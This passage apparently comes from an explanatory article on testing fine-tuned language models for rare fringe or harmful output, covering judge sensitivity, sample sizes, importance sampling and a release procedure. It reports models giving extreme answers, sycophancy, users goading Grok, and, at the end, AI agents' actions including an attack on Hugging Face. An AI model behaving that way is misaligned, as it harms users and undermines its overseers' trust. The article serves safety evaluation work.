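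People share some of that suspicion. The models averaged 3.9 on the statement that politicians usually don't reveal the true motives for their decisions, and people in an earlier survey averaged 4.05 on the same scale. The gap was larger on the statement that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities, where the models averaged 3.8 and people 2.9.

The models also agreed moderately with statements favouring open-minded thinking, so some of their agreement may come from a tendency to agree with any statement in the questionnaire.

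The scores depend heavily on the prompt. When Corso and colleagues listed a few conspiratorial statements in the prompt as the respondent's beliefs, average agreement rose above 4.5. Giving the model an age, sex, income and political party to imitate moved its answers toward neutral, which raised its agreement with claims it had previously rejected.

A number on a scale may also not match what a model writes at length, as Terry found in the sports experiment.

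Questionnaires are therefore most useful for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, with the same prompt and settings. If the model's average on the UFO statements rose from 2.2 to 3.5, the developer would have good reason to read its longer answers. An unchanged average would be weaker evidence that the model is safe, because Graham and colleagues' right-leaning model shifted only modestly on average and still gave extreme answers to some open questions.

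### How much the test itself changes the score

Developers often summarise a model's safety as the percentage of harmful requests it answers harmfully. In several recent experiments, changing a minor detail of the training or the test noticeably changed this percentage.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same harmless, general-purpose questions and answers, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance elements of training. They gave each copy 440 unsafe requests. At one point in training, the most compliant copy fulfilled 82% of them and the least compliant 73%. A developer who trained one copy with an entropy bonus and one without could mistake a gap like this for the effect of the bonus.

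Scores also varied more across repeated tests of a single fine-tuned copy than across repeated tests of the original model. When prompted for an insult aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned model produced a rebuke of the user in one answer and a xenophobic attack in another.

The instructions given to the judge matter even more. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used each version to judge the same answers from six models. It judged 13.3% to 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the version. For GPT-4.1, the share varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

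Copyright requests varied most, by 39.6 points. Misinformation, the category closest to fringe text, varied by 5.4 points, but its average harmful rate was only 7.3%, so the wording could still make a large relative difference. Zhang had no human labels to show which instructions were most accurate.

Changing the test questions can reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model more harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics. According to the same judge, the fine-tuned model was less harmful than the original on one set of unsafe requests and more harmful on another.

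Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that a judge can mistake incoherent answers for unsafe ones. Some of their models trained on multiple-choice science questions began to answer safety questions with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these answers unsafe. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the harmful rate appeared to rise from 27.0% to 48.7% after this training. Exploratory fine-tuning can also make a model less coherent, so their advice to measure coherence alongside safety applies here.

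A better definition, for example one that covers polite pseudoscience and exempts fiction, may not fix the judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judge models and found them broadly unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety departed from their existing tendencies. The developer should first try the judge on answers that people have already labelled.

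### How many answers are enough?

Even a perfect judge can only find fringe text in the answers it sees. Suppose a model gives a fringe answer with probability $p$ each time. The probability that $n$ independent answers include no fringe text is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of seeing at least one fringe answer is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the probability $p$ that an answer is fringe is 0.1%, a test with 100 answers has a $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%, chance of including at least one fringe answer. The developer would see no fringe output in more than nine out of ten such tests.

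For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, $(1-p)^n$ must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, $n$ must be at least 2,995. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, so the minimum $n$ is roughly $3/p$. Detecting an output that occurs once in a million answers takes about 3 million samples.

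By the same formula, if 3,000 answers contain no fringe text, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. A model that writes 10 million answers a day could still produce nearly 10,000 fringe answers a day. That might be tolerable for claims that the Earl of Oxford wrote Shakespeare's plays, but not for calls to attack a religious minority.

Finding one fringe answer doesn't show that fine-tuning caused it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the rate of fringe answers from 0.1% to 0.2%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, a developer needs about 23,500 answers from the model before fine-tuning and as many after.

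Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful output small samples miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most probable token at every step, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

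Some of these could be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if every answer were safe. Olmo's much lower figure suggests the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the number of samples. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways. When one request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million attempts. The estimate was 28% for the rewording most likely to produce a harmful answer, which had nearly the same meaning. A tester who can sample only 3,000 answers should therefore spread them over many questions and wordings.

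### Estimating rare outputs from fewer answers

Generating 3 million answers, and judging them all, is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost through importance sampling, which draws answers from a model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the difference. They make this second model by steering the original toward harmful answers. If $q(x_i)$ is the steered model's probability of writing answer $x_i$, $p(x_i)$ is the original model's, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate from $k$ answers is

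$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the steered model writes harmful answers 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times as probable under the steered model as under the original. In 500 answers, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as 0.001. The estimated rate for the original model is 0.05 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably have included no harmful answers.

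Angell and colleagues tested the method on harmful requests, sycophancy and false claims, and it matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. A developer could try steering the model toward conspiratorial thinking instead, but the estimate will be unreliable if the steered model rarely writes the kinds of fringe text that the original would.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address a different gap, between the few questions in a test and the many that users ask. They estimate how likely each test question is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then measure how the highest of these probabilities rises as the test grows. The logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of questions.

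For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions produces a fringe answer once in $10^6$ attempts and the worst of 1,000 does so once in $10^4$. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 questions will produce a fringe answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

Jones and colleagues used 900 questions about dangerous substances to predict the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test questions resemble the ones users will ask, so it can't be used to predict the risk from a new kind of question, such as those neo-Nazis used to goad Grok.

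### A release procedure

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to write stranger fiction. The findings above suggest the following procedure:

1. **Test the model before and after training.** Keep the questions, temperature and judge's instructions the same. If the budget allows, train several copies with different random seeds, so that chance differences between copies are visible.
2. **Ask neutral questions on unrelated topics**, such as sleep, careers and medieval history, in many wordings. Add conversations in which a user already holds a suspicion, and requests to describe a fringe claim. Report the three results separately.
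3. **Sample repeatedly**, at every temperature that users will be able to choose. Decide the number of samples from the rarest output that would be unacceptable.
4. **Have people review the extremes.** Fraser and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's answers to hateful requests could have a low average toxicity and still include some highly toxic ones.
5. **Release the model to a few users first**, and look for fringe claims as well as complaints.
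6. **Keep the earlier version ready**, and decide in advance what would trigger a return to it.

Rare fringe answers are hard to find through human review, even when a judge screens the answers first. Suppose 30 of 30,000 test answers are fringe. A judge that catches 61% of them, the share of hallucinated summaries that HARPO's judge caught, would find about 18. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other answers, people would have to read about 318 answers to confirm those 18. The remaining 12 would be among the nearly 30,000 answers that passed, and reading 300 of those at random would have only about an 11% chance of finding even one. A second judge that makes different mistakes would probably help more than this random check.

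A limited release, like any small sample, can easily miss rare outputs. If a trial produces 10,000 answers and a dangerous output occurs once in a million, the chance of seeing it is about 1%. The trial is better at revealing common problems that arise from questions the testers didn't think of.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes several of these steps: testing before release, a trial with a few users and a return to the previous model. Fraser and colleagues report that OpenAI's fine-tuning service for outside developers logs a safety evaluation.

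Research supports repeated sampling and neutral questions better than companies' accounts of their releases do. Betley, Graham and their colleagues used questions on unrelated topics to find side effects of narrow training. Most of Jones's co-authors worked at Anthropic, but they present their forecasts as a research method, not as a description of how Anthropic approves models.

Laboratories can also stop work before a model is ready for release. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September the Associated Press reported a further pause in training the company's latest models. That month OpenAI also called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These measures were a response to the actions of AI agents, including an attack on Hugging Face,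 rather than to fringe text.
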